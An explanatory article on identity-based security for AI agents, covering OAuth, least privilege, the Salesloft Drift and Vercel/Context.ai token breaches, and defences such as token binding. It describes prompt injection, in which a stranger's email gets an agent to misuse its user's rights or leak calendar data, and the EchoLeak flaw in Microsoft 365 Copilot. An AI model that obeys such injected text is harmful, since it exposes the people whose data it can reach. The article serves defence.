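# Identity as the security boundary for software run by AI agents: permissions, revocation and access to data

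## Why the boundary moved from the network to identity

A security boundary is the point at which a computer system decides whether to let a request through. In most companies, that point used to be the edge of the network. For software that AI agents run, the boundary now depends mostly on identity, meaning who or what is making the request, what it may do, and how quickly someone can revoke its permissions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a mailbox or changing a database record.

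A principal is anything a system can identify and grant rights to, whether a person, a program or an agent. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorization decides what that principal may do. A thief who signs in with a stolen password has gotten past authentication, while an intern who can open the payroll file has been identified correctly but authorized to do too much. AI agents run into both problems, but authorization tends to cause more trouble because an agent commonly acts with all the rights of the person who connected it.

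### The network perimeter

In the older design, a company kept its file servers, databases and internal applications behind a firewall, which filters traffic between two networks according to rules. Machines inside the firewall could reach these systems directly. Employees outside the office first connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that places a distant laptop on the company's network. In a retrospective on its own move away from this model, Google (2019) called it the way most organizations protect themselves.

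Perimeter security uses a machine's place on the network to judge whether to trust the person using it. This was reasonable while staff, computers and data were all in the same buildings. But an intruder who takes over a single machine inside the network gains the same trust. Ward and Beyer (2014) write in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has relatively easy access to the company's privileged internal network.

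Cloud services and remote work then separated companies' buildings, machines and data. A company may keep its mail with one provider, its customer records with another and its source code with a third. No network that the company controls contains all three, and a request from an employee's phone to the mail provider does not pass through the firewall at the head office. Remote work also took employees outside the company's network. Google dates its doubts about the network boundary to 2011, and the first reason it gives is productivity, because a growing number of its employees were not always in the office.

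### BeyondCorp and zero trust

BeyondCorp is the system that replaced this arrangement inside Google. Ward and Beyer describe its two main changes, removing the requirement for a privileged internal network and moving Google's corporate applications to the public internet. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a page that introduces the framework, traces the start of the work to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009.

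An application on the open internet needs its own access control. In Google's design, a proxy stands in front of the applications, and an engine behind it decides whether to allow each request. Suppose an engineer opens the bug tracker from a café. The proxy identifies her laptop by a certificate and her through the company's sign-on service. The engine then checks whether engineers may use the bug tracker and whether the company manages the laptop and keeps it up to date. It runs the same checks when she is at her office desk, and it can deny her access there if the laptop has missed an important update. Access depends on the device, its state and its user, and Google considers internal and external networks equally untrusted (Osborn, Beyer and Saltonstall, 2016).

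The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the approach into general guidance in 2020 under the name zero trust. *NIST Special Publication 800-207* describes a shift of defences from static network perimeters to users, assets and resources. Under its definition, nobody is trusted merely for being on the local network or using a company-owned machine. The system authenticates and authorizes both the person and the device before it opens a session with a resource. The name is slightly misleading, since a company that adopts zero trust comes to depend heavily on its sign-on service and its records of who may do what.

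Both schemes were designed for a person sitting at a device. A growing share of requests comes instead from a program on another company's servers, acting for a person who may not be present. The service has no laptop to inspect, so it has to rely on the credential the program presents. In most consumer and office software, that credential comes from OAuth.

### One OAuth grant, from consent to data

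OAuth is the standard by which a user lets one application act in another without sharing a password. Before OAuth, an application that wanted to read someone's calendar often asked for the calendar password. This gave it every right the user had, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other connected application. The Internet Engineering Task Force published OAuth 2.0, the current main version, in 2012.

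Suppose an employee wants an AI assistant to read her calendar. In the commonest form of the procedure, the following happens.

1. The assistant's vendor registers with the calendar provider. It receives an identifier and names the web address to which the provider may send users back.
2. The employee clicks a button to connect her calendar. The assistant sends her browser to the provider's sign-in page, together with its identifier and a list of scopes. A scope is a named set of operations, such as "read calendar events".
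3. She signs in with the provider, so the assistant never handles her password. The provider shows her the scopes and she agrees to them.
4. The provider sends her browser back to the assistant with a code that works once and expires within minutes.
5. The assistant's server exchanges that code for an access token and often also for a refresh token. An access token is a short-lived credential that the assistant presents with each request, typically for an hour or so. A refresh token lasts much longer and serves only to obtain new access tokens.
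6. The assistant asks the calendar service for next week's events and attaches the access token. The service checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, that its scope covers reading events, and that the provider issued it for this service. The service for which a provider issued a token is the token's audience.
7. The service looks up what the employee herself may see and returns the events. When the access token expires, the assistant uses the refresh token to get another. She does not have to be present.

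The assistant can perform only the operations that the scope permits and that the employee may perform herself. A grant of this kind can therefore give the assistant fewer rights than the employee has, but not more. If the scope covers everything the employee may do in that service, the assistant has all of her rights there.

Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The calendar service in step 6 checks the token but not who sent it, so someone who copies the access token can get the same events as the assistant until the token expires. The second factor that the employee may have entered in step 3, such as a code from her phone, does not prevent this, because the service does not request it again. The audience check limits a different abuse, in which a service that legitimately received a token uses it to get data from another service. The Model Context Protocol,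 an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, requires servers to make that check.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard answer to how broad a scope should be in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a survey of ways to control access on shared computers. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights that the job requires. They argued mainly that fewer rights limit the harm from an accident or an error. They added that if few programs have a given right, investigators have fewer programs to examine after it is misused. They also wrote that least privilege gives designers a reason for where to place "firewalls" inside a computer system.

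The principle of least privilege applies to programs as well as to people. Under it, a program that works for an employee should have fewer rights than she has, because her job is larger than any one task she gives it. Giving the program all her rights violates the principle even if those rights are exactly right for her.

Least privilege limits how much harm a program can do with its rights. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains how a program with legitimate rights can use them for the wrong person. Hardy tells a story he called nearly true about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which translated programmers' code into a form the machine could run, recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the operators gave it the right to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose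 where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file for writing because it had the right to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

Every check worked as intended. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on a name the user had supplied. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and making a request to open a file that did not indicate which one it was relying on. As a remedy, he proposed capabilities, which are references that both name an object and carry the right to use it. A user who cannot write to the billing file then has no usable reference to give to the compiler.

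### What per-user software changes

Per-user software acts with one person's access, and a model generates or steers its behaviour for that person at run time. Examples include an assistant that acts on the request "move my Thursday meetings" and a small application that a model writes for one employee. OAuth, least privilege and the confused deputy problem all apply to such software, though none of them fits it easily.

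A conventional calendar application does only what its code specifies. A reviewer who sees from the code that it only lists events can accept a scope that also permits deleting them, because the program never uses that permission. Careful programming could therefore make up for an overly broad scope, unless someone stole the token. An AI agent with the same scope has no such fixed limit. The model chooses each operation based on the text in its context, and it may choose any operation the scope permits, so the scope describes much more closely what may actually happen.

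Hardy's problem also becomes harder to fix with agents. The only dangerous input his compiler took from its user was a file name, which a programmer could have checked. An agent reads mail, documents and web pages, and any sentence in them could be a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction. A stranger with no rights to an employee's mailbox can therefore exploit the employee's rights to it by sending a message that gets the agent to use them.

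Over the years an employee also collects access to shared folders, old projects and other people's calendars. Much of it does no harm, because she has forgotten about it and would never look. An agent that searches everything she can open can find a forgotten salary spreadsheet in seconds. The file service's log will often show her name beside the search, because the agent was impersonating her, meaning the service could not tell them apart. The alternative is delegation, in which the grant names both the person and the agent.

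The work also involves several companies. The employee types a request to the assistant's vendor. The vendor's server sends it, perhaps with part of her mail, to the company that runs the language model, and then calls the mail, file and calendar providers in turn. Her employer may not operate any of these machines. Each company has its own principals, logs and administrators, and only the tokens connect them.

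### An assistant with mail, files and calendar

An example with invented numbers makes the difference between broad and narrow grants easier to see. The employee has 40,000 messages in her mailbox, 3,000 calendar entries and access to 20,000 files, 15,000 of them owned by colleagues. These numbers are not unusual for someone who has spent several years at a company. She can read, create, change and delete records in each of the three services, which makes twelve kinds of operation. She can also send mail, share a file with an outsider and invite an outsider to a meeting, for a total of fifteen.

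She asks the assistant to find half an hour next week for a call that a supplier has proposed by email, and to reply to the supplier. The assistant needs to read one thread of six messages and next week's twenty calendar entries, and to send one reply to one address, but it doesn't need any files.

| | All her rights | Read-only scopes in all three services | Grant for the one task |
|---|---|---|---|
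| Messages within reach | 40,000 | 40,000 | 6 |
| Files within reach | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Calendar entries within reach | 3,000 | 3,000 | 20 |
| All records | 63,000 | 63,000 | 26 |
| Kinds of operation | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Duration | until someone ends the grant | until someone ends the grant | minutes |

The grant for the task exposes about 2,400 times fewer records than her full rights do. Read-only scopes, which many people would consider cautious, leave all 63,000 records open to the assistant and prevent it from doing this job, because it can't delete or send anything. Duration matters as well. A grant that outlasts its task becomes standing access, so anyone who steals the token can use it even when no task needs it.

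Even the narrow grant can leak data. If the supplier's message contains a prompt injection, the assistant may still put next week's calendar entries into its reply, and the supplier could learn whom the employee is meeting. Showing the assistant only free and busy times would reduce the leak further. Few services, however, offer permissions this narrow. Google Drive has a scope that covers only the files a user opens or creates with the application, but the ordinary scope for reading Gmail covers the whole mailbox, and no scope covers just six messages. Someone has to build the narrower limit on top of the scope, usually with an intermediary that keeps the broad token and forwards only the requests that belong to the task.

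### Is identity the new perimeter?

Security companies often sum up this history in the slogan "identity is the new perimeter." The best-known annual breach statistics appear at first to count against it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using cases from police forces, incident response firms, insurers and others. Among breaches not caused by errors or insider misuse, attackers first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing came next at 16%, followed by credential abuse, such as the use of a stolen password, at 13%, down from 22%. Pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone with an invented story, often live on the telephone, accounted for 6%.

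The ranking is real, but the claim that usually goes with it, that this had not happened in 19 years, is poorly supported. It comes from Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) repeats it on the company's authority. Although the study is in its 19th edition, Verizon writes there that it has been tracking initial entry points for "a few years now", so the statistic supports a record of only that length.

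Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in method. Verizon tracked pretexting as a way in for the first time in this edition, and some cases that would previously have counted as credential abuse moved there. Without the change, the figure for credential abuse would have been 16%. The analysts also collected far more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One flaw that a criminal group exploits at hundreds of companies can add hundreds of breaches to the count, so some of the rise in breaches through exploited flaws may come from the change in the sample. Verizon attributes the rise to slow patching. Organizations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

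Mark Orlando makes the case for identity in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026* (Orlando, 2026). He is field chief technology officer of Push Security, which sells protection against identity attacks, so he has an interest in the answer. He adds phishing to credential abuse, as counted under the old method, and gets 32%, against 31% for vulnerabilities. He also points out that the four ways in that Verizon names cover only 66% of cases. The sum is correct, but it supports his case less than he suggests. Phishing can deliver malicious software instead of collecting a password, so not all of its 16% belongs to identity. The same sum for the previous year gives 38% against 20%, so the lead of identity attacks shrank from eighteen points to one, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the identity picture as "broadly stable".

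What attackers do after entry is a better argument for the move to identity. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other technique counted this way, and calls it a chokepoint for defenders. An attacker who comes in through a flaw in a web server usually has few rights there and looks for an account with more. To study this stage, Verizon took the techniques for gaining higher rights or stealing credentials in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and sorted the recommended countermeasures. Restricting permissions helps against about 65% of the techniques, secure configuration against 33%, password policy against 30% and patching against about 10%. The shares overlap because one technique can have several countermeasures. They also count techniques rather than attacks, so a rare technique weighs as much as a common one. Even so, the gap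 between restricting permissions and patching is large. In a separate set of assessments, 16% of organizations had permissions so loose that an attacker with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrative account or system.

These figures support only a narrower version of the slogan. Patching remains the main defence against initial entry, and a flaw in the software that checks tokens can let an intruder bypass every permission that depends on it. Identity largely determines how far an intruder gets after entry. It matters more for per-user software, because customers of a hosted mail or file service rely on the provider to patch it. Verizon notes that in cloud services, authentication and authorization are usually the parts left to the customer.

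Customers do not handle those parts well. Verizon attributes many of the past year's widely reported cloud incidents involving suppliers to weak authentication or a failure to enforce least privilege. Suppliers and other third parties played a role in 48% of all breaches, up from 30%. That figure overlaps with the 31% because it also includes flaws in products that a company bought and runs itself. Cloud platforms offer so many fine-grained permissions that Verizon's analysts consider it almost impossible for administrators under normal time pressure to make informed decisions about least privilege. In the third-party cloud accounts that one of Verizon's partners monitored, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Verizon advises paying special attention to service and machine accounts, which programs use, because it expects attackers to turn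 to them as AI agents spread.

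## Tokens stolen from AI vendors: Salesloft Drift and Vercel

An AI vendor that works in its customers' mail, files or sales records has to keep a token for each connection. It needs these tokens when customers aren't signed in, so it stores them on its own servers. Most are bearer tokens, and an intruder who copies them can open the connected accounts without signing in. In August 2025 an attacker did this to companies that used Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft. In the spring of 2026 an attacker used a token taken from the AI start-up Context.ai to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies.

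### From Salesloft's source code to its customers' tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and collect sales leads. An administrator at each company connects it to the company's other systems through OAuth or with an API key, a fixed secret that identifies a program to a service. The most important connection in this breach was to Salesforce, an online database where companies keep customer records and support requests.

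Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. The findings are on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the vendor posts security notices. Mandiant's final summary dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025, so the attacker had access for about four and a half months before the first known theft of customer data.

Between March and June the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store source code. The attacker downloaded several code repositories, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and searched for secrets. For part of this the attacker used personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular GitHub user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

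*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping such attacks, treats both the first entry into GitHub and the exact method of extracting the tokens from AWS as unknown. It labels part of its account informed speculation, and it attributes the move from GitHub to AWS to access keys that programmers had left in the repositories. Mandiant's list of repairs includes replacing secrets found in code, which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

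SpecterOps explains the chain with the clean source principle, under which anything that a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. Salesloft kept deployment secrets for AWS in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could get into AWS. It kept customers' Salesforce tokens in AWS, so anyone who controlled AWS could get into the customers' Salesforce systems. The security of even a carefully configured Salesforce system therefore depended on who could read Salesloft's code repository. SpecterOps suspects that most customers never considered this dependency and saw Drift only as an approved application.

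### The export from Salesforce

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's threat intelligence group dated the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The group tracks the attacker as UNC6395. They found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attacker used genuine tokens, so Salesforce treated the requests as if they came from Drift.

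Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that had put Drift on its website, reconstructed the attack on its own Salesforce system. The attacker first logged in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and one second later requested a list of every type of record in the system. The next evening they fetched the structure of the support cases and ran a broad query on them. On 14 August they counted the accounts, contacts and users and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept, which Cloudflare interprets as preparation for avoiding detection.

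After two days without activity, the attacker counted Cloudflare's support cases. The theft took place on 17 August from a different network address. At 11:11:56 the attacker started a job in Salesforce's bulk interface, which is used to move large sets of records, and by 11:15:18 the job had copied the text of the cases but not their attachments. Twenty-four seconds later the attacker deleted the job to hide the traces, but Cloudflare's staff could still reconstruct the events from other logs.

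Cloudflare concludes that the attacker reached only support cases, but its own timeline also lists a query for the names, telephone numbers and last sign-in dates of up to twenty users. The additional harm is small, but the query shows that the token's access went far beyond what a website chat agent needs.

The attacker mainly wanted more credentials. Customers who ask for technical help often paste logs, keys or passwords into their messages, and support staff may copy these into their notes. Such secrets are easy to find in bulk. For example, the identifier of a long-term AWS key begins with AKIA, so a text search of a million support messages would list every one. Larsen and colleagues saw the attacker look for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data for analysis. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens.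 It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

It is uncertain how much the attacker gained from these secrets. In late August, Tyler McLellan, an analyst in the Google group, said that Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its current investigations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent*. Researchers at Astrix Security later reported at least one attempt to open AWS storage areas whose names the attacker had probably read in stolen Salesforce data, according to Help Net Security's *Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud among the affected by Salesloft breach*. The report does not establish that the attempt succeeded.

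Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", which Help Net Security reported as more than 700 companies impacted. Salesforce said a small number of its customers were affected. Cloudflare's own estimate was hundreds of organizations, the same order of magnitude as Google's. McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had let the attacker reach the tokens of any organization linked to Drift, so exposure was much easier to establish than actual theft. Some targeted organizations, including the sign-on company Okta, lost nothing.

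### Revocation in stages

Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the main route in a single step, but the remaining ones took longer:

- 19 August: Salesloft issued its first alert.
- 20 August: Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens that Drift held for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its application marketplace.
- 28 August: Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to customers' mailboxes, and had used some of them on 9 August. Google revoked the tokens granted to Drift Email and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace, its package of mail, calendar and file services for companies.
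- 5 September: Salesloft took Drift offline. By then it had also replaced the keys with which Drift identified itself to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those themselves.
- 7 September: Salesforce restored its connections to Salesloft's products except Drift, as reported in Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations Except Drift Following Hacks*. It had disabled all of them as a precaution.
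- 16 September: Drift came back online, with some connections to other services still missing.

Google told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped once the two companies revoked access on 20 August. The attacker had finished at Cloudflare three days earlier, on 17 August, and Cloudflare learned of the breach only on 23 August. Anyone who steals a token for a large database needs it for only a few minutes, so revoking access twelve days after the first theft mostly protects organizations that the attacker has not yet reached.

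The gap between 20 and 28 August arose because Salesloft underestimated the damage. It had said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, so it first revoked only the Salesforce tokens. But Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, by CyberScoop's count. After finding the mail thefts, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. This was the safer assumption from the start, because the attacker could have copied any of them.

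### Vercel and one employee's grant to Context.ai

Attackers reached Vercel through a single permission grant. In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product in which AI agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), a statement of 19 April, Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when asked for permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

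In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It did not learn until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. The theft happened before the shutdown, and shutting down a vendor's servers does not disable copied tokens.

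According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the same employee's Vercel account, then one of Vercel's internal environments. There the attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that customers had not marked as sensitive. An environment variable is a named value that a hosting platform passes to an application when building or running it. Developers use them for harmless settings and also for database passwords and API keys.

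Vercel has not published how the attacker turned a token into control of an account. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists a few possibilities, including passwords found in mail or files and a company sign-on that opened other systems. A token that gives access to mail also gives access to password-reset links and sign-in codes sent there, so an overly broad grant to an AI assistant may expose much more than the mailbox.

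The widely repeated explanation for the break-in at Context.ai, the first step in the attack, is less well supported. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* traces it to a Context.ai employee whose computer was infected with Lumma Stealer in February 2026. Lumma is an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens. The computer's browser history showed searches for cheating scripts for the game Roblox, a common source of such infections. The stolen data included credentials for Google Workspace and several developer services.

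Hudson Rock, which sells data on infostealer infections, bases its argument on finding only this one infection at Context.ai in its database. It calls the link "highly probable", which seems fair. Neither Context.ai's statement nor Vercel's bulletin mentions malware at Context.ai, but Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its evidence.

### Why the variables marked sensitive fared better

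Vercel's platform uses sensitive variables but does not show them again. In its first account of the breach, quoted in The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through AI tool*, Vercel said that it stores these variables in a way that prevents anyone from reading them and that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed their values. Its final bulletin also describes only non-sensitive variables as compromised.

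Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the company encrypts all customer variables at rest (in storage), so encryption alone does not explain the difference. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals the disk or a copy of the database. But Vercel's dashboard also let customers' developers view non-sensitive variables, which the platform had to decrypt on request. An attacker with enough access to Vercel's internal systems could make it do the same. A table in Trend Micro's analysis wrongly lists non-sensitive variables as unencrypted at rest and cites Rauch as the source, which contradicts the analysis's own summary of his statement. The error points readers to the wrong fix, because more encryption would not have stopped an intruder who was using the system that decrypts the variables.

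Vercel's sensitive setting was off by default, so if a developer added a payment key without turning it on, others could read the key back. Trend Micro argues that a protection people must turn on for each secret will rarely be used. This is plausible, although nobody has published the share of Vercel's variables that had it on. Vercel now lists "stronger defaults" among the changes it made after the breach. It also warned customers that deleting a project did not remove the danger, because a stolen database password keeps working until someone changes it at the database.

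### What the early accounts got wrong

Trend Micro first reported that the compromise began in June 2024 and lasted 22 months. On 21 April it corrected this to February 2026 and about two months. The earlier date could not have been right for these tokens, because Context.ai released the product that collected them only in June 2025. The February date comes from Hudson Rock's infection report, while the companies themselves place the AWS break-in in March. Trend Micro also withdrew its claim that customers' secrets were exposed across the platform, since the attacker had needed access to each team's variables. It said it regretted overstating the damage.

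According to statements from Vercel and Context.ai, the attacker entered Vercel through the Vercel employee's Google account. In an early account, Hudson Rock noted that the infected Context.ai employee belonged to a team with its own projects on Vercel, and suggested that this access had helped the attacker move into Vercel's infrastructure.

Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers. On 22 April it reported that a wider search of its logs had found a small number of further accounts compromised in the same incident. The search also found customer accounts with signs of compromise that did not appear to come from Vercel's systems. Rauch said that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and that threat intelligence pointed to malware spread in search of valuable tokens, according to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'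 exposed*. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026 and has not given a total number of affected customers.

Two other claims remain unconfirmed. One customer said publicly that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key that existed only on Vercel. If he was right, a stolen key had surfaced nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, though that would not show that Vercel already knew of it. According to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million. Known members of the group denied involvement, and Trend Micro treats the seller's list of data, which included source code and employee records, as unverified.

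### The two breaches side by side

| | Salesloft Drift | Vercel, through Context.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Who consented | An administrator at each customer | One Vercel employee, with a work account |
| What the token allowed | Bulk reading of a company's support cases in Salesforce; for Drift Email, reading the connected mailboxes | Everything the product asked for in the employee's Google Workspace account ("Allow All") |
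| Where it was stored | Drift's AWS environment | Context.ai's AWS environment |
| How it was noticed | Salesloft detected a problem in Drift on about 19 August; customers such as Cloudflare heard from Salesloft and Salesforce | Context.ai noticed the break-in in March but missed the token theft; Vercel has not published how it noticed its own intrusion |
| What stopped it | Revocation of the Salesforce tokens on 20 August and of the mail tokens by 28 August | Vercel has not published the decisive step; customers had to replace the exposed credentials |

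In both cases the attacker used tokens from sign-ins that had already succeeded, so the victims' sign-in checks, including second factors, gave no protection. The cases differed most in who had consented to the access, and that difference determines which defences would have helped. Drift's customers had chosen the product as companies and connected it on purpose. At Vercel, one person had signed up for a consumer tool, and its AI vendor had access to the employer's mail and files even though the employer was not its customer.

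### Administrator approval, narrower scopes and network addresses

An administrator can require approval before an outside application gets a token for the company's accounts. The Google Workspace admin console also lists the applications that employees have connected and lets administrators revoke an application's access. Hudson Rock published instructions for finding the Context.ai application there. If Vercel had required approval, the employee's click on "Allow All" would have sent a request to an administrator instead of issuing a token, and the intruder at Context.ai would have had no Vercel token to steal.

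Requiring administrator approval would probably not have prevented the Drift breach. Drift came from an established vendor, was listed in Salesforce's marketplace and had features that hundreds of companies wanted. An administrator who examined the application would have found nothing wrong with it, because the weakness was in how Salesloft handled its code and keys. Trend Micro recommends treating every connected application as a vendor with lasting access to company data, by reviewing it, reauthorizing it periodically and watching for unusual use. Regular reviews remove forgotten connections but are much less likely to reveal a secret in a supplier's code repository.

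Narrower scopes would have helped more against the Drift attacker. A chat agent has to create a contact or a support case and perhaps check whether a visitor is already a customer, but it hardly needs years of support correspondence. If the token had allowed only those operations, the bulk export would have failed. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside applications the least privilege they need and not to connect them through administrators' accounts. Connecting a vendor through an account with fewer permissions limits its access even when the vendor asks for broad scopes.

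The same attacker also stole tokens for the Drift Email connection from the same vendor. These tokens opened only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected, and Google said that the attacker could not have reached any other account in the same company. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed mailbox and no effect on its Salesforce system. By contrast, the attacker used one Salesforce token to take the text of Cloudflare's support cases. One mailbox can still contain a great deal, and a tool that analyses mail has to read it, so such a product has fewer permissions that can be removed.

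The benefit of a narrower scope is harder to judge in the Vercel case. A token limited to files that the employee opened with the AI product would have kept the attacker out of the mailbox. Vercel has not explained one step of the attack, so it is unclear whether this limit would also have prevented the account takeover.

One of the best-documented successes against the Drift attacker relied on an older method, trusting only certain network addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attacker tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta is describing its own defences, but the control it credits is a Salesforce setting, not a product Okta sells. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses, so other customers could have applied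 the same rule.

A rule that limits access to approved IP addresses has to be precise. Drift ran on AWS, and the attacker first logged in to Cloudflare from an AWS address, so a company that had approved all of Amazon's addresses would have let the attacker in. Okta had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed addresses before it could turn the restriction on, and it complains that many cloud services do not offer the setting. No public account of the Vercel breach gives the addresses from which the attacker used the token.

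### Secrets that nobody can read back

At Vercel, sensitive variables stopped the attacker at the last step, after every earlier step had succeeded. They are the only defence discussed here that is known to have held after the intruder got inside. They work because the person configuring an application enters a secret once and never needs to see it again. If the value is lost, the developer creates a new key and enters that.

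The protection is limited because the application must be able to use the secret. An intruder who can deploy code to a customer's project can write a program that prints the secret, so Vercel's advice to look for unexpected recent deployments makes sense. But deploying code requires more permissions than reading a list, and it leaves a record the customer can see.

The same measure would have protected very little at the companies that used Drift. The secrets in their Salesforce systems were in ordinary messages that support staff have to read, such as "here is my key, it doesn't work". A company can search incoming cases for anything that looks like a key, remove it and ask the customer to replace it. Cloudflare ran a similar search after the theft.

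Salesloft also could not have made the OAuth tokens unreadable to its own software. A service that only checks a secret, such as a sign-in page, can store a one-way fingerprint of it and compare fingerprints, but a vendor that presents a secret to another service needs the secret itself. The vendor can reduce the number of programs and people with access to the tokens, for example by separating the system that holds them from the one that runs the chat. Mandiant's list of measures for Drift includes isolating the points where Drift connects to other services.

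### Tokens bound to the client's key

A different approach leaves the token readable but makes it useless on its own. The client, here the vendor's server, must prove with every request that it holds a private key, and the service rejects the token without that proof. There are two standard ways to do this.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, works with signed messages:

1. The client generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and can show the public key to anyone.
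2. When it asks for an access token, it sends the public key and a short message signed with the private key. The provider puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. For each request the client signs a new message, which contains the address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint in the token. If they do not match, it refuses the request.

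Mutual TLS moves the proof into the encrypted connection. On an ordinary secure website only the server shows a certificate, but here the client shows one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service then compares the client's certificate with a fingerprint in the token. The client doesn't have to sign each request, but the method is awkward for companies whose encrypted connections end at an intermediate server, which must reliably pass on the certificate.

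Either method would have stopped the Drift attacker from using copied tokens on rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. It would also have stopped the use of the Context.ai token, provided that the thief had the token but not the key. Customers cannot add this protection on their own, because the vendor's application and the service that accepts the token both have to support it. Okta, which recommends DPoP in its article on the breach, sells products that include it.

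The condition about the key matters a great deal when the attacker is inside the vendor's systems. OAuth has a similar protection for refresh tokens. A server application normally has to present its own secret along with the token, which stops a thief who has only the token. At a vendor, however, the same program can often reach both, and Mandiant found that the Drift attacker had taken secrets from environment variables as well as code. The attacker would also have taken a private key stored in the same place.

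Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes a later breach at Klue, another vendor that connects to its customers' Salesforce systems. On 11 June 2026 an attacker used a stolen GitHub personal access token to insert code into the Klue service that handles outside connections, and the code collected OAuth access and refresh tokens. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the affected servers and replaced the credentials that morning. The attacker's code ran as part of the program that legitimately uses the tokens. Even if the tokens had been bound to a private key, the code could have read the key from the program's memory, or sent its own requests through the program without copying the key, and Salesforce would have received a correct proof each time. Requests sent through the program would also have come from Klue's usual addresses, so an address restriction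 like Okta's would have allowed them.

A vendor can keep the private key in separate hardware, or in a key service that signs messages and never releases the key. An attacker who controls the vendor's server can still request signatures, but a copied token is useless elsewhere, so the attacker has to keep working through the vendor's systems, and the vendor can end the access by turning the service off. An attacker could also request signatures in advance and save them for later. DPoP lets a service prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh value that the service has just issued. With this arrangement, any token the intruder copied from Context.ai would have stopped working when the company closed its AWS environment in March, even though it did not yet know that anyone had taken the tokens.

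## An assistant with its user's full read access: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The attackers in the Drift and Vercel breaches had to steal tokens before they could read anyone's data. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, required only an email to an employee. Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office applications, including Word, Outlook and Teams, and it can answer questions using anything its user has permission to read. Aim Security, the start-up that found the flaw, showed that an outsider's email could get Copilot to leak some of that data.

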